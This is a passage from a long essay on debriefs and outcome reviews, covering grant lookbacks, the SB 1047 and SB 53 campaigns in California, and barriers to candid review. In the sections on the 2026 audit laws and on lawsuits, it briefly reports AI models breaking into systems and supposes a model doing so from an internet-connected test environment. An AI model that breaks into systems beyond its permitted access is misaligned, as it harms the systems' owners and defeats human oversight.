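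The arithmetic supports Davis on single grants. But a funder that dismisses each failure will never find out that the grants it gave a 50 percent chance of success actually had a 20 percent chance, unless it also scores its predictions in bulk, as Open Philanthropy did. Some failures also carry a lesson. One grantee hoped to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States but helped only 58. Staff learned that American farmers were less interested than they had assumed and that the visa process was harder. They did not renew the grant, mostly for that reason. After it ended, two of the farms secured 59 more visas, so staff may have drawn even this lesson too early.

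GiveWell's lookbacks are the most detailed of these reviews. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, from July 2025, compares two grants with the original forecasts. GiveWell gave $17 million to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to have their children vaccinated. It had expected the grant to avert 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because each child cost about $20 to enrol instead of $40. GiveWell also funded Helen Keller Intl to expand vitamin A supplements in Nigeria. Its estimate of the deaths this grant averted in the first two years fell from 2,200 to 450, because fewer children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had assumed and more would have received supplements anyway.

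Nobody counted these deaths. Each comparison is between an old model and a newer one with better data, and GiveWell says it is highly uncertain about the vitamin A figures. GiveWell could still learn something from one grant here, because a programme that enrols thousands of children gives a good measurement of the cost per child, which it can use in its next decision. A fund that pays one researcher for six months has nothing similar to measure.

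GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, a recap of a June 2026 webinar, adds three more cases. The chlorine dispensers from the unanswered forecast turned out to have about a third as many users as GiveWell had estimated, and it did not renew a grant of around $65 million. A lookback on mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found the grant about as cost-effective as forecast. In the third case, the closest to policy work, GiveWell had paid for advisers to help Tanzania's government treat children with pneumonia, and the share of clinics stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48 to 90 percent. But the government was already working towards this, so staff checked medicines the advisers had not worked on and found that stocks of those had grown more slowly. This comparison is weaker than a control group but far better than nothing, and an AI policy funder could do something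 similar by comparing an issue it funded with a similar one it did not.

GiveWell chose its first lookbacks partly because the grants were large or important, so they can't show how often its grants succeed.

GiveWell also keeps a public list of its own mistakes. GiveWell (2019) includes overaggressive marketing in 2007, charity ratings that confused readers, and, from 2016, a failure to publish all its relevant research. GiveWell planned to catch up on publishing in 2020 but posted no update that year. In September 2023, it reported that it had made progress but had more to do (GiveWell's later version of the list). By emergency managers' standard, this lesson was still only partly learned after seven years, and anybody can see that because GiveWell left the entry up.

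### An outcome review for a small fund

Small funds can't review their grants the way GiveWell does. The LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time on other work, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a review like his. The Transformative AI Fund will have a full-time team and promises quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, the first by the end of 2026. Outside groups can also do some of the checking. For example, Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) assessed GiveWell and other organisations that recommend where to donate.

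About eighteen months after a round of 30 grants, a fund with part-time staff could score the predictions for all of them and examine a sample of six more closely. Four of the six should be chosen at random, and the other two could be the largest grant and the one the reviewers argued about most. If the fund only looks at grantees who apply again, it will miss those who gave up.

The fund should also look up five applicants it narrowly rejected. Some will have found money elsewhere, some will have done the project without any, and some will have dropped it. Those who went ahead unfunded give the best indication of what a grant would have changed. Five cases are too few to estimate the fund's success rate, but if one rejection was clearly a mistake, the reviewers can reread their notes to see what put them off.

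For each case, the group asks which assumption turned out wrong and whether any current application relies on the same one. Most cases will produce no lesson, and the group should be willing to write that down. Another risk is that grants with visible results, such as conferences and videos, will start to look better than they are simply because their audiences are easy to count.

### Candour and public verdicts

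An outcome review depends on grantees telling the fund what went wrong, and they have good reasons not to. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Can Feedback Fuel Change at Foundations?* (2011) describes foundations as surrounded by people predisposed to tell them what they want to hear. Outcome bias makes this worse, because grantees have more reason to hide failures if funders mark them down for bad luck.

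Anonymous surveys help with questions about process. Overdeck Family Foundation ran its own surveys for years but wasn't sure how much weight to put on the answers, and then hired outsiders to give grantees more anonymity (*The Results of Our Grantee Perception Report, and Our Commitment To Improvement*). Surveys reach successful applicants much more easily than rejected ones. In 2025, GiveWell heard from 75 of the 100 contacts whose investigations had led to a grant, but only 5 of the 22 whose investigations had not. Its average satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5 therefore comes almost entirely from people it funded. Cal Wellness' *Honest Feedback* (2018) reports a survey sent to 272 declined applicants and 202 grantees, which is a better design if enough of the declined applicants answer.

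Surveys can't show whether a particular project worked, and a fund can't follow up on anonymous answers. Independent data can sometimes settle that question. GiveWell learned about the chlorine dispensers because a separate study in Kenya found far lower use than the grantee's routine monitoring had shown. GiveWell and the grantee then commissioned surveys in Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell attributes the gap to several factors, and it could have arisen without anyone being dishonest. No such data exists for a single researcher, so the fund has to make it safe for grantees to be honest. It could have someone with no say over renewals hold the conversation, and promise that a frankly reported failure won't count against the next application. Grantees will believe this promise once they have seen the fund renew someone who admitted a failure.

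Publishing the verdicts would undo much of that. Sempere shared his grant-by-grant judgements privately with some of the fund's managers and published only two examples. He thought that most grantees had taken worthwhile risks, that a public bad review could lead others to treat them poorly, and that some of his judgements would be wrong. Even careful evaluators can make mistakes. Twelve days after publishing its first lookbacks, GiveWell discovered that it had put the deaths averted by its $120 million in grants to New Incentives at about 27,000 instead of 45,000, and it corrected the page. A large charity can withstand such an error, but somebody who received $40,000 to work alone for a year might lose the next job before the correction appeared.

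Funds can still publish findings without naming anyone, as in Sempere's table of totals. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the LTFF described fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, which let donors see where the line fell without exposing any applicant. An outcome review could describe failed grants the same way, as long as the field is large enough that readers can't guess who the grantees were.

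## Debriefs of policy campaigns: California's SB 1047

People who campaign for a law usually learn the result sooner than grantmakers do, often on a date they know in advance. But the person who decides may not give their real reasons. For example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, in September 2024, and supporters, critics and onlookers each explained the veto differently. The bill's author tried again the next year.

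### The bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill as SB 294 in September 2023. Under the proposal, as described in his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, AI labs would test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found. The full text followed on 7 February 2024 as SB 1047, sponsored by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster.

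The final version of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors every year, be able to shut down models under their control, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). On 15 August Wiener amended it heavily on industry advice, dropping a proposed state agency and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

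### Rival explanations of the veto

Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power instead of the risk they posed, and argued that smaller models could prove just as dangerous, so the public might feel safer than it was. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

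Supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to AI safety campaigners, published an account from anonymous sources on the campaign. It argues that neither side had wanted the bill to cover small models, since opponents feared that it would and supporters had promised that it wouldn't. It attributes the veto to favours Newsom owed. The investor Ron Conway had helped to organise tech companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, had given $200,000 to oppose the recall, and had apparently lobbied against the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* adds that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Newsom had presidential ambitions.

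In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener complained about the timing of the governor's criticisms, saying he would have welcomed them while there was still time to change the bill.

Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, blames the bill's design. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, he argues that it regulated a general-purpose technology instead of risky uses of it, and held developers liable for what other people did with their models. He compares this to penalising carmakers for accidents. Bailey says that Newsom agreed with the critics, but the passage he quotes is about how the technology is used, and the veto message does not mention liability.

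Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, also criticize the drafting, especially in the first draft. They think the bill became so controversial partly because it began with perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language, which might have affected open models (those that anyone can download and modify). They disagree with Bailey on liability. Developers already have a duty under ordinary negligence law to take reasonable care, so in their view the final bill mostly clarified that duty. Kohler and Klaus work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and had less at stake than the other writers, but they were not wholly detached. Carnegie's head, Tino Cuéllar, joined the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*.

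Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* explains why the bill's opponents seemed to be losing. Air Street is an investment firm, so it had an interest in lighter regulation, and it published the essay before the veto, when it expected the bill to become law. The essay faults opponents for accusing supporters of doing Big Tech's work, which legislators found complicated and insulting, for arguing on X, where legislators spend little time, and for offering no alternative policy. The opponents won in September, when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. They may have improved their campaign by then, or public argument may have mattered less than private access to Newsom. The second explanation fits the account in Astral Codex Ten, which doubts that the loudest opponents had the most political clout.

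Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, donors may have fought the bill because of its liability rules. But each explanation has implications that an investigator could check.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The bill picked out models by size and ignored how people used them | Newsom | Whether he signs a later bill with the same focus |
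| Donors and lobbyists persuaded the governor | Astral Codex Ten, Transformer | Dated records of who spoke to his staff; whether he signs a bill the same people still oppose |
| Liability for a general-purpose technology | Bailey | Whether opponents relent when a bill drops liability and keeps the rest |
| The first draft gave critics too much to attack | Kohler and Klaus | Whether opponents' letters softened after 15 August |
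| The governor's office raised its objections too late | Wiener | Messages between the two offices before September |

None of the essays draws on the private records, so they rely mostly on arguments about motive. One exception is the market evidence in Astral Codex Ten. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If investors had expected the bill to do serious damage, the veto should have raised AI share prices by about a third of that damage. Four large AI-related stocks rose by 0.5 percent on average, the same as the wider technology index. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to do serious damage, at least to large companies, but it doesn't show what Newsom believed or what his donors told him.

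### Why the essays are not a debrief

A debrief of the campaign would have started from its members' original aims, but nobody seems to have published them. Astral Codex Ten lists what supporters gained from losing: they showed they could stand up to tech companies, put their warnings on record, and learned that about 65 percent of Californians were on their side. If the sponsors wrote down in February 2024 that they wanted those things even if the bill failed, the campaign partly succeeded. Without such a record, readers can't tell whether these were original aims or consolations identified after the loss.

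The writers also never met to compare facts. Astral Codex Ten gives the final votes as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, while Bustamante gives 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. This difference is minor, and anybody could settle it from the Legislature's records. It is much harder to find out who knew about the governor's objections in July, and the easiest way would have been to meet with the people who had been speaking to his staff.

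Each author was also defending a position. Bailey used the veto to argue for more research and against liability, and Astral Codex Ten was encouraging people who had just lost. Advocates have little reason to publish their own side's mistakes, and Astral Codex Ten attributes the defeat almost entirely to other people.

This may have led supporters to miss a useful idea. Dean Ball, a prominent critic who had called the bill sweeping in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, suggested breaking it into smaller parts, such as transparency rules or whistleblower protections. Astral Codex Ten quotes him at length but doubts that any opponents would change their minds, since they had ignored the earlier concessions. The bill that became law a year later looks a lot like what Ball suggested.

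### What SB 53 did differently

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model above a set amount of computing power |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, with liability | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |
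| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Protected whistleblowers | Almost anyone working on the models, including contractors | Employees in certain safety roles |

The expert group reported in June 2025, and its recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, with little on liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Astral Codex Ten had mocked the group when Newsom announced it, but Wiener had said he looked forward to working with it. He based the new bill on its report and wrote to AI companies for suggestions. This time the governor's office joined talks on the text before the final votes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence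 industry* (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for helping to refine the bill.

The campaign made concessions to achieve this. In the last few weeks, amendments removed the audits, which the expert group had recommended, and cut the maximum fine for a catastrophic event from $10 million to $1 million. So SB 53 succeeded if the aim was a signed law, but did much less well if the aim was independent checks on developers.

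### Lessons or changed politics

The campaign for SB 53 addressed two of the complaints from 2024, so learning probably explains some of the difference. Wiener had said that the governor spoke up too late, and in 2025 their offices worked together. Critics had attacked SB 1047's liability provisions, and SB 53 dropped them. Wiener told TechCrunch, in an interview reproduced in All Global News' *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*, that he had followed the path the governor laid out, and that large labs fought less hard because the new bill was about transparency. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53 and mentioned the lessons of the earlier bill. Newsom also deserves some of the credit, since he set up the expert group.

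Politics had changed as well. By September 2025 most of the leading developers had signed a European code of practice that committed them to writing safety frameworks, so SB 53 required little new of them. The federal government had also moved away from AI safety, which strengthened the case for state action. But a law also faced new opposition. Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI had backed a new political fund to fight regulation, and Meta had launched its own. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes big companies spending millions on a late effort to stop SB 53, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet among the bill's opponents.

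SB 53 also provides some of the evidence that was missing in 2024. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which covers only the largest companies. That objection probably did not decide the veto, although the expert report may have met his demand for better evidence. He also signed SB 53 despite protests from much of the industry, so donors could not block every AI bill. But SB 53 would cost them far less than SB 1047, and it also dropped liability and audits, so we can't tell from his signature alone which of these changes mattered.

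California returned to the idea of AI audits in 2026. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to audit AI, and AB 1405, which requires auditors to register with the state. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit may reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of stationing auditors inside AI companies and of a government-verified "kill switch", much like the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

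Probably little of this came from lessons from SB 1047. Two legislators other than Wiener wrote the new laws, which passed in the same summer that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins. When Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Jerry McNerney, pointed to that week's warnings about AI (La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial*). Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him that year, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*, so a signature in 2026 is weak evidence of a good campaign. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, had questioned Wiener about SB 53 in a committee hearing, so she at least knew the earlier fight well.

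### A debrief after each fixed point

A coalition could learn more by debriefing during the campaign. Like the debrief designs for research projects and grant rounds, this proposal is untested.

When a bill is introduced, the coalition writes one page stating what law its members want, which provisions they would give up, who they expect will oppose the bill, and how likely they think it is to get through each stage. Members then meet for half an hour, or ten minutes when events are moving fast, after each committee hearing, major amendment, and floor vote, and after the signature or veto. Legislators amended SB 53 on 29 August and 5 September and held the final votes on 12 and 13 September, so its supporters would have had several short meetings in about two weeks.

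The details of a campaign are lost quickly. On 17 September, four days after the last vote, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many details of the amendments, and his staff said they were unable to explain who had asked for which changes. They may have been protecting private conversations, but the Legislature doesn't publish who changes a bill either (San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). If the coalition doesn't write this down the same week, it may be impossible to reconstruct.

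Each sponsor sends someone who did the work, and the members take turns facilitating. The legislator's staff can join for the first ten minutes to go over the facts, then leave, because partners will be reluctant to criticise the bill's author in front of his staff. The group looks at the old and new text, the letters for and against, the vote, and its own first-day page. It asks the usual four questions and agrees on one or two changes that somebody must make before the next fixed point.

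One person keeps a private record of events, predictions and decisions, without noting who said what. The record shouldn't go to the legislator's office, because it could then be released in response to a records request. The Senate committee that handled the newspaper's request withheld messages to Wiener's staff, but the exemption it used was optional. After the governor signs or vetoes the bill, the coalition writes a one-page version for allies in other states, leaving out its negotiating positions.

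New York's campaigners could have used such a page in late 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their entire AI safety bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The sponsors kept their stronger rules, but a note from California about which parts of SB 53 its supporters considered losses would have helped them argue against the draft.

### A meeting in May 2024

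Suppose SB 1047's sponsors had met on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1. (Only the vote and its date are real.) Their first-day page had predicted a narrow win. The facilitator asks why it was so easy, and someone says that most tech companies have not started lobbying yet. Another member says a legislature this friendly is unlikely to reject the bill, so the biggest remaining risk is a veto by the governor. She asks who has spoken to the governor's office, and nobody has.

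They agree on two changes. One member will ask the governor's staff by mid-June which provisions the governor could not accept. Another will pay a lawyer who represents start-ups to read the bill and report the most alarming interpretation she can honestly defend. On SB 1047, the lawyer would probably have picked out the perjury penalty, which stayed in the bill until August. The governor's staff might have declined to answer, as they often do about pending bills, but the sponsors would have known that in June, with more than two months left to look for another way to learn his objections. By the time of the veto, they could no longer change the text.

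### Objections

Opponents might read the record, which is a good reason to keep it short and to list the provisions the coalition would give up on a separate page kept by one person. But opponents already know a lot from the amendments and hearings, and Air Street's essay urged them to study the safety movement's successes. They would gain little from learning that the sponsors wished they had called the governor's office earlier. Opponents can also become allies. Garry Tan, whom Astral Codex Ten named as an influential opponent of SB 1047, backed Wiener's later bill against technology monopolies (Semafor's *California Sen. Wiener on a new AI bill*). If the record sticks to events, it would embarrass nobody if a former opponent like Tan read it.

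The groups behind SB 53 were not the same as those behind SB 1047, but people tend to stay in the field after a coalition dissolves. Nathan Calvin spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and by the time of SB 53 he was a vice president at Encode. Each member organisation should have its own copy of the private record and its own people responsible for keeping it. Debriefing during the campaign also helps, because members can use what they learn before the coalition dissolves.

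The most serious objection to debriefing a campaign is that each one happens only once. A veto is a single result with several possible causes, so a coalition that draws a general rule from it will often be wrong. After the SB 1047 veto, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that legislators would concentrate on broad consumer protection laws in 2025. Those bills stalled, and California passed SB 53. Reviewers may also fall into outcome bias and judge the campaign's decisions by the veto. If SB 1047 had a one-in-three chance, as the markets implied, its supporters may have run a sensible campaign and lost.

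But many parts of a campaign repeat. A bill goes through several hearings, amendments and votes, and after each one coalition members can compare what they predicted with what happened. If they expect an amendment to win over three companies and it wins over one, they learn something about those companies, even if the governor later vetoes the bill. The coalition can also turn its best explanation of the veto into a prediction to test in the next campaign. One such prediction is "if we ask his staff for objections in the spring, we will hear most of them before the final vote", which SB 53's supporters could have checked within a year. "He vetoed it because of his donors" is hard to test without his private records.

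## What stops teams from debriefing

Even a ten-minute debrief after a committee hearing takes time from preparing for the next one, and the people in it may not want to say what went wrong. How hard these problems are to solve depends on the work, so the table compares the six cases. Few published sources describe routine debriefs in AI safety, grantmaking or campaigning, so for these three the table lists the facilitators and owners proposed in the previous sections.

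| Case | Length of episode | Speed and clarity of feedback | Standard to compare with | Outside facilitator | Who owns the follow-up | Who might punish candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army training exercise | Hours to days | Same day, mostly clear | Published steps for each task | Usually | A named member of the unit | Commanders who see the results |
| Emergency exercise | Hours to a day or so | Same day, but real disasters are years apart | Targets set by each city or county | Usually | The agency named in the plan | Politicians, grant funders, partner agencies |
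| Cardiac arrest in hospital | Minutes | Minutes for a heartbeat, weeks for survival | International guidelines | Rarely | The unit's senior staff | Senior colleagues, patients' lawyers |
| AI safety project | Weeks to months | Days for a bug, years for the project's value | Only for parts, such as accurate grading | Rarely | A named team member | Managers, clients, courts after an incident |
| Grant round | Weeks | Years, and noisy | The fund's own criteria | Rarely | A fund manager | Donors, or the fund itself if a grantee is speaking |
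| Policy campaign | Months to years | Votes are clear, reasons are not | None | No, members take turns | A named coalition member | Allies, the bill's author, opponents who obtain the record |

The last three cases have slower feedback, weaker standards and fewer neutral facilitators than the first three. Researchers have also studied them least. Allen and colleagues point out that recent work on debriefs comes largely from organisations where errors can kill, such as hospitals, airlines and fire services. They leave open how much debriefs help elsewhere, since a near miss is less serious there and people could spend the time on other work.

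### Time pressure

The average debrief in the 2013 meta-analysis took about 18 minutes. A team that holds one every week spends 0.75 percent of a 40-hour week on it, and must raise its output per hour by about 0.76 percent to break even. These percentages are the same for any team size, but preparation raises them. If one member of a three-person team also spends 15 minutes collecting events from the logs, the team spends 69 of its 7,200 working minutes on the debrief and preparation, or just under 1 percent.

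The required gain is small. If teams' weekly output has a standard deviation of 15 percent of the average, a gain of 0.76 percent is an effect size of about 0.05, which is a sixth of 0.3, the bottom of the range that seems reasonable for a well-run debrief.

But the trials don't prove that a weekly debrief saves as much time as it takes. Researchers mostly measured how well people did the task they had just debriefed, and a higher score on a checklist doesn't always mean that a team gets more done. If that task takes four hours a week, the team has to do it in 7.5 percent less time to make up for an 18-minute debrief. Teams in the average study also debriefed only about three times. A team that debriefs every week will hold around fifty a year, and by the twentieth it may have run out of problems it can fix. On the other hand, a good fix keeps saving time, so a debrief that saves everybody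 two minutes a week makes up for its 18 minutes in nine weeks.

*Practice of debriefing of critical events* (Teles, Silva and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 186 Portuguese anaesthesiologists. Of these, 53 percent said their workload left no time for debriefs, 51 percent said their colleagues weren't interested, and 24 percent said they had no suitable place to meet. The respondents strongly agreed that debriefing was important (4.8 out of 5) but disagreed that their institution had a proper debriefing culture (2.0). Two-thirds had suggested a debrief that never took place. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so they probably reached more people who favour debriefing than a random sample would have, and lack of interest may be more common than the survey suggests.

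Markel, Lück and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Paediatric Life Support Recommendations*, found much the same among 750 doctors who treat children in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Of these doctors, 48 percent said structured debriefs after emergencies happened rarely or never, although 91 percent of those who had recently attended one found it helpful. The researchers conclude that the main barrier is lack of time, not reluctance. That is plausible, but they didn't ask why debriefs weren't happening, and the doctors who attended may have been the keenest on debriefing.

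Training people to debrief doesn't seem to be enough. *Critical Event Debriefing in a Community Hospital* surveyed 130 staff. Of those who answered the question about training, 61 percent had received some, but half of all respondents had never or rarely taken part in a debrief.

The busiest teams may lose the most by not reflecting. Schippers, West and Dawson, in *Team Reflexivity and Innovation*, asked staff at 98 English general practices how much their team discussed and adapted the way it worked. Three outside experts rated the changes each practice had introduced in the past year. Practices that reflected more had also made better changes where each doctor had many patients, but reflection made no measurable difference where doctors had fewer. Practices with a heavy workload and little reflection had the lowest ratings, and the other combinations were fairly similar.

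This is only a correlation. Teams that communicate well may do both, or a successful change may encourage a team to talk more. The study also doesn't show that a heavy workload made anybody reflect less. The evidence for that is indirect. Staff say in surveys that it did, and *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) cites earlier research in which groups under threat became less flexible just when they needed to adapt.

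*The impact of a fellow-driven debriefing program after pediatric cardiac arrests* describes how a children's intensive care unit in New York, which had rarely held debriefs, came to hold them after 63 of 75 arrests over 19 months. The unit made its fellows, doctors training in intensive care, responsible for the debriefs because they attended every arrest, including those at night. The fellows had a script and a yearly workshop, and senior doctors told them each month how often they were complying. The median debrief lasted 20 minutes. The share of arrests followed by a debrief rose from 75 percent in the first ten months to 94 percent in the last nine. For most of the 12 arrests without a debrief, the explanation was that a nurse or doctor was too busy.

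The programme shows that a busy unit can make debriefs routine, but the only evidence that they helped comes from staff surveys, in which 62 percent said communication during arrests had improved. Only 11 percent of staff said that the lessons often reached colleagues who had missed the arrest.

Teams whose work comes in short episodes may need to debrief less often. *Okay, let's talk* describes operating teams at two hospitals that held 135 of about 210 possible debriefs. Some teams that did only short operations found debriefs too long compared with the surgery, and agreed to hold one at the end of the day instead. Similarly, an AI safety team that runs several small tests a week could hold one debrief each Friday, as long as it picks one or two runs to discuss.

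For most office teams, the best remedy is to make the debrief the default, as in New York. When the team plans the project, it schedules the debrief and names someone to run it. Any member should also be able to call an extra debrief without persuading the others, which would address the problem in Portugal, where people suggested debriefs that never happened.

### Fear of blame

In the Portuguese survey, 42 percent of respondents said that feeling criticised or judged was a barrier. The true figure may be higher, because "too busy" is an easier reason to give. The timing of debriefs is part of the problem. A nurse interviewed for *What Is Teamwork?*, a study of a team that resuscitates newborn babies, said the team tended to debrief after a poor outcome, even if the process had gone well, so debriefs had negative associations.

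People are more willing to talk about their errors if they don't expect colleagues to hold the errors against them. Edmondson calls this psychological safety, a shared belief that a team is safe for taking personal risks such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In an earlier study, she found that teams within a single hospital could differ widely in this. One nurse said nobody was afraid to tell the manager about a drug error, because the drugs were so toxic. A nurse on another team said that people who made mistakes were "put on trial".

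She then studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company, using surveys, interviews and observers' ratings. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and experimenting, and in turn got higher performance ratings. Differences in psychological safety accounted for 63 percent of the variation in learning behaviour as members described it, but only about a third when observers rated it. The lower figure is more reliable, because members who feel good about their team may give it high marks for everything.

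For example, members of one of the teams, which stained furniture parts, said they used to respond to complaints about drips by looking for mistakes by whoever had complained, but now they thanked the person and fixed the drips. On another team, which produced brochures, one member said the leader didn't want to know if things weren't going well. People there kept their questions to themselves, and some were planning to leave.

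Like the study of general practices, this one can't establish causes. A team that performs well has less to be afraid of, so success may produce psychological safety as well as result from it. Later research has mostly supported the links. State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* describes a 2017 meta-analysis that confirmed most of the expected relationships, although many were only moderate.

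Leaders can make a debrief safer by choosing when to speak. Anderson and Balzer (1991), in *The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups*, randomly assigned 19 teams that worked in university student housing to hear their leader's opinion either as soon as they had heard the problem or later in the discussion. Teams whose leaders waited proposed significantly more solutions, which raters judged more feasible and more likely to be adopted. The experiment was small, and the teams were solving typical housing problems, not reviewing their own work, but a leader's early opinion could easily have the same effect on a debrief.

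A leader can admit her own mistakes first, as senior leaders of the Army's opposing force did, and still speak last about causes and solutions. For example, the lead of the evaluation team might open with "I agreed to test a second model and never moved the deadline", then wait to discuss the grader until the engineer and the analyst have explained what they saw.

A debrief won't help if the leader later uses an admission against the person who made it. If the team doesn't trust the leader not to do this, someone else should run the debrief. Allen and colleagues suggest that members may speak more freely to a facilitator from outside the team, although they found little research comparing outside and internal facilitators. Two small teams that can't afford an outside facilitator could each have a member run the other's debriefs.

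Allen and colleagues argue that debriefs can build psychological safety as well as depend on it, because people see what happens when someone admits an error. A team could therefore start before everybody feels safe, with a low-stakes episode that went fairly well.

### Confidential work and lawsuits

Outsiders can use what people say in a debrief, even if the team protects those who speak up. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If an AI company's model breaks into somebody's system, the victim's lawyers would value notes from a debrief a month earlier recording that the test environment was still connected to the internet. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody writes such notes.

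Involving a lawyer doesn't necessarily keep a review private. American law protects confidential requests for legal advice and documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts and usually doesn't cover ordinary business reviews. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's outside law firm had arranged the report, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned something similar anyway. A weekly debrief would be even harder to protect. Federal courts generally don't let people use a later fix to prove earlier negligence, so companies have a little more protection when they act on what they learn.

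Medicine and aviation have legal protections designed to encourage candour. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send reports and analyses of safety problems to specialised organisations. The law keeps this material confidential and, with narrow exceptions, out of court. It also bars hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith. The confidentiality doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. Courts have disagreed about whether the law protects reports that state law already requires hospitals to keep.

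Aviation relies more on anonymity. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA runs the system because pilots had been wary of reporting their mistakes to the FAA, which could take away their licences. NASA removes names before sharing anything. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

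Neither system covers AI companies. An independent body could collect anonymous near-miss reports from them without any new law, and METR's publication of its own near-misses suggests that some organisations would contribute. But keeping such reports out of court would require legislation, and only a regulator could promise not to penalise the people who wrote them. Legislators would also have to decide how much to protect, because a law that covered the logs as well as the team's discussion of them could let a company hide evidence from the people it had harmed.

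A team can keep its record short, listing the dated events, the agreed changes and who is responsible for each. The events are probably in the logs already, so repeating them adds little legal risk. The record can leave out speculation about who was careless, which won't help the next project. If somebody has already been harmed or a lawsuit seems likely, the team should talk to a lawyer before it meets, and it must not delete anything.

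Confidentiality can also keep people out of a debrief, for example when only two members of a team are allowed to see a client's unreleased model. When outside partners do attend, they may be too polite in front of each other, and *Making the Case for Reflection at Work* (Futrell, 2015) warns that staff may hesitate to say what went badly. The people with access can hold the full debrief and then pass on the lesson without the details. For example, the lesson "Before a full run, read ten answers that the grader marked wrong" discloses nothing about the client or its model.

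### The belief that there is no next time

Some people skip debriefs because they think they won't get to use the lessons. A campaigner may expect only one chance at a law, and an AI safety researcher may believe that transformative AI is so close that every hour should go into the current project. This reason would apply even to a team with a free afternoon, so it is separate from being busy.

A team that never repeats a project can usually still apply what it learns from a debrief, because it will soon run another experiment or send another draft. If it debriefs every two weeks during a six-month project, it will hold 13 debriefs and can apply the lessons of the first during the remaining 24 weeks. Somebody who expects only one more year of useful work still has about 50 weekly cycles in which to learn and improve.

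A short horizon affects which changes are worth making. A fix that takes 18 minutes and saves two minutes a week isn't worth making with six weeks to go. A team in a hurry should choose the fixes that make up the time they take soonest, and may be right to postpone rebuilding its software or never do it.

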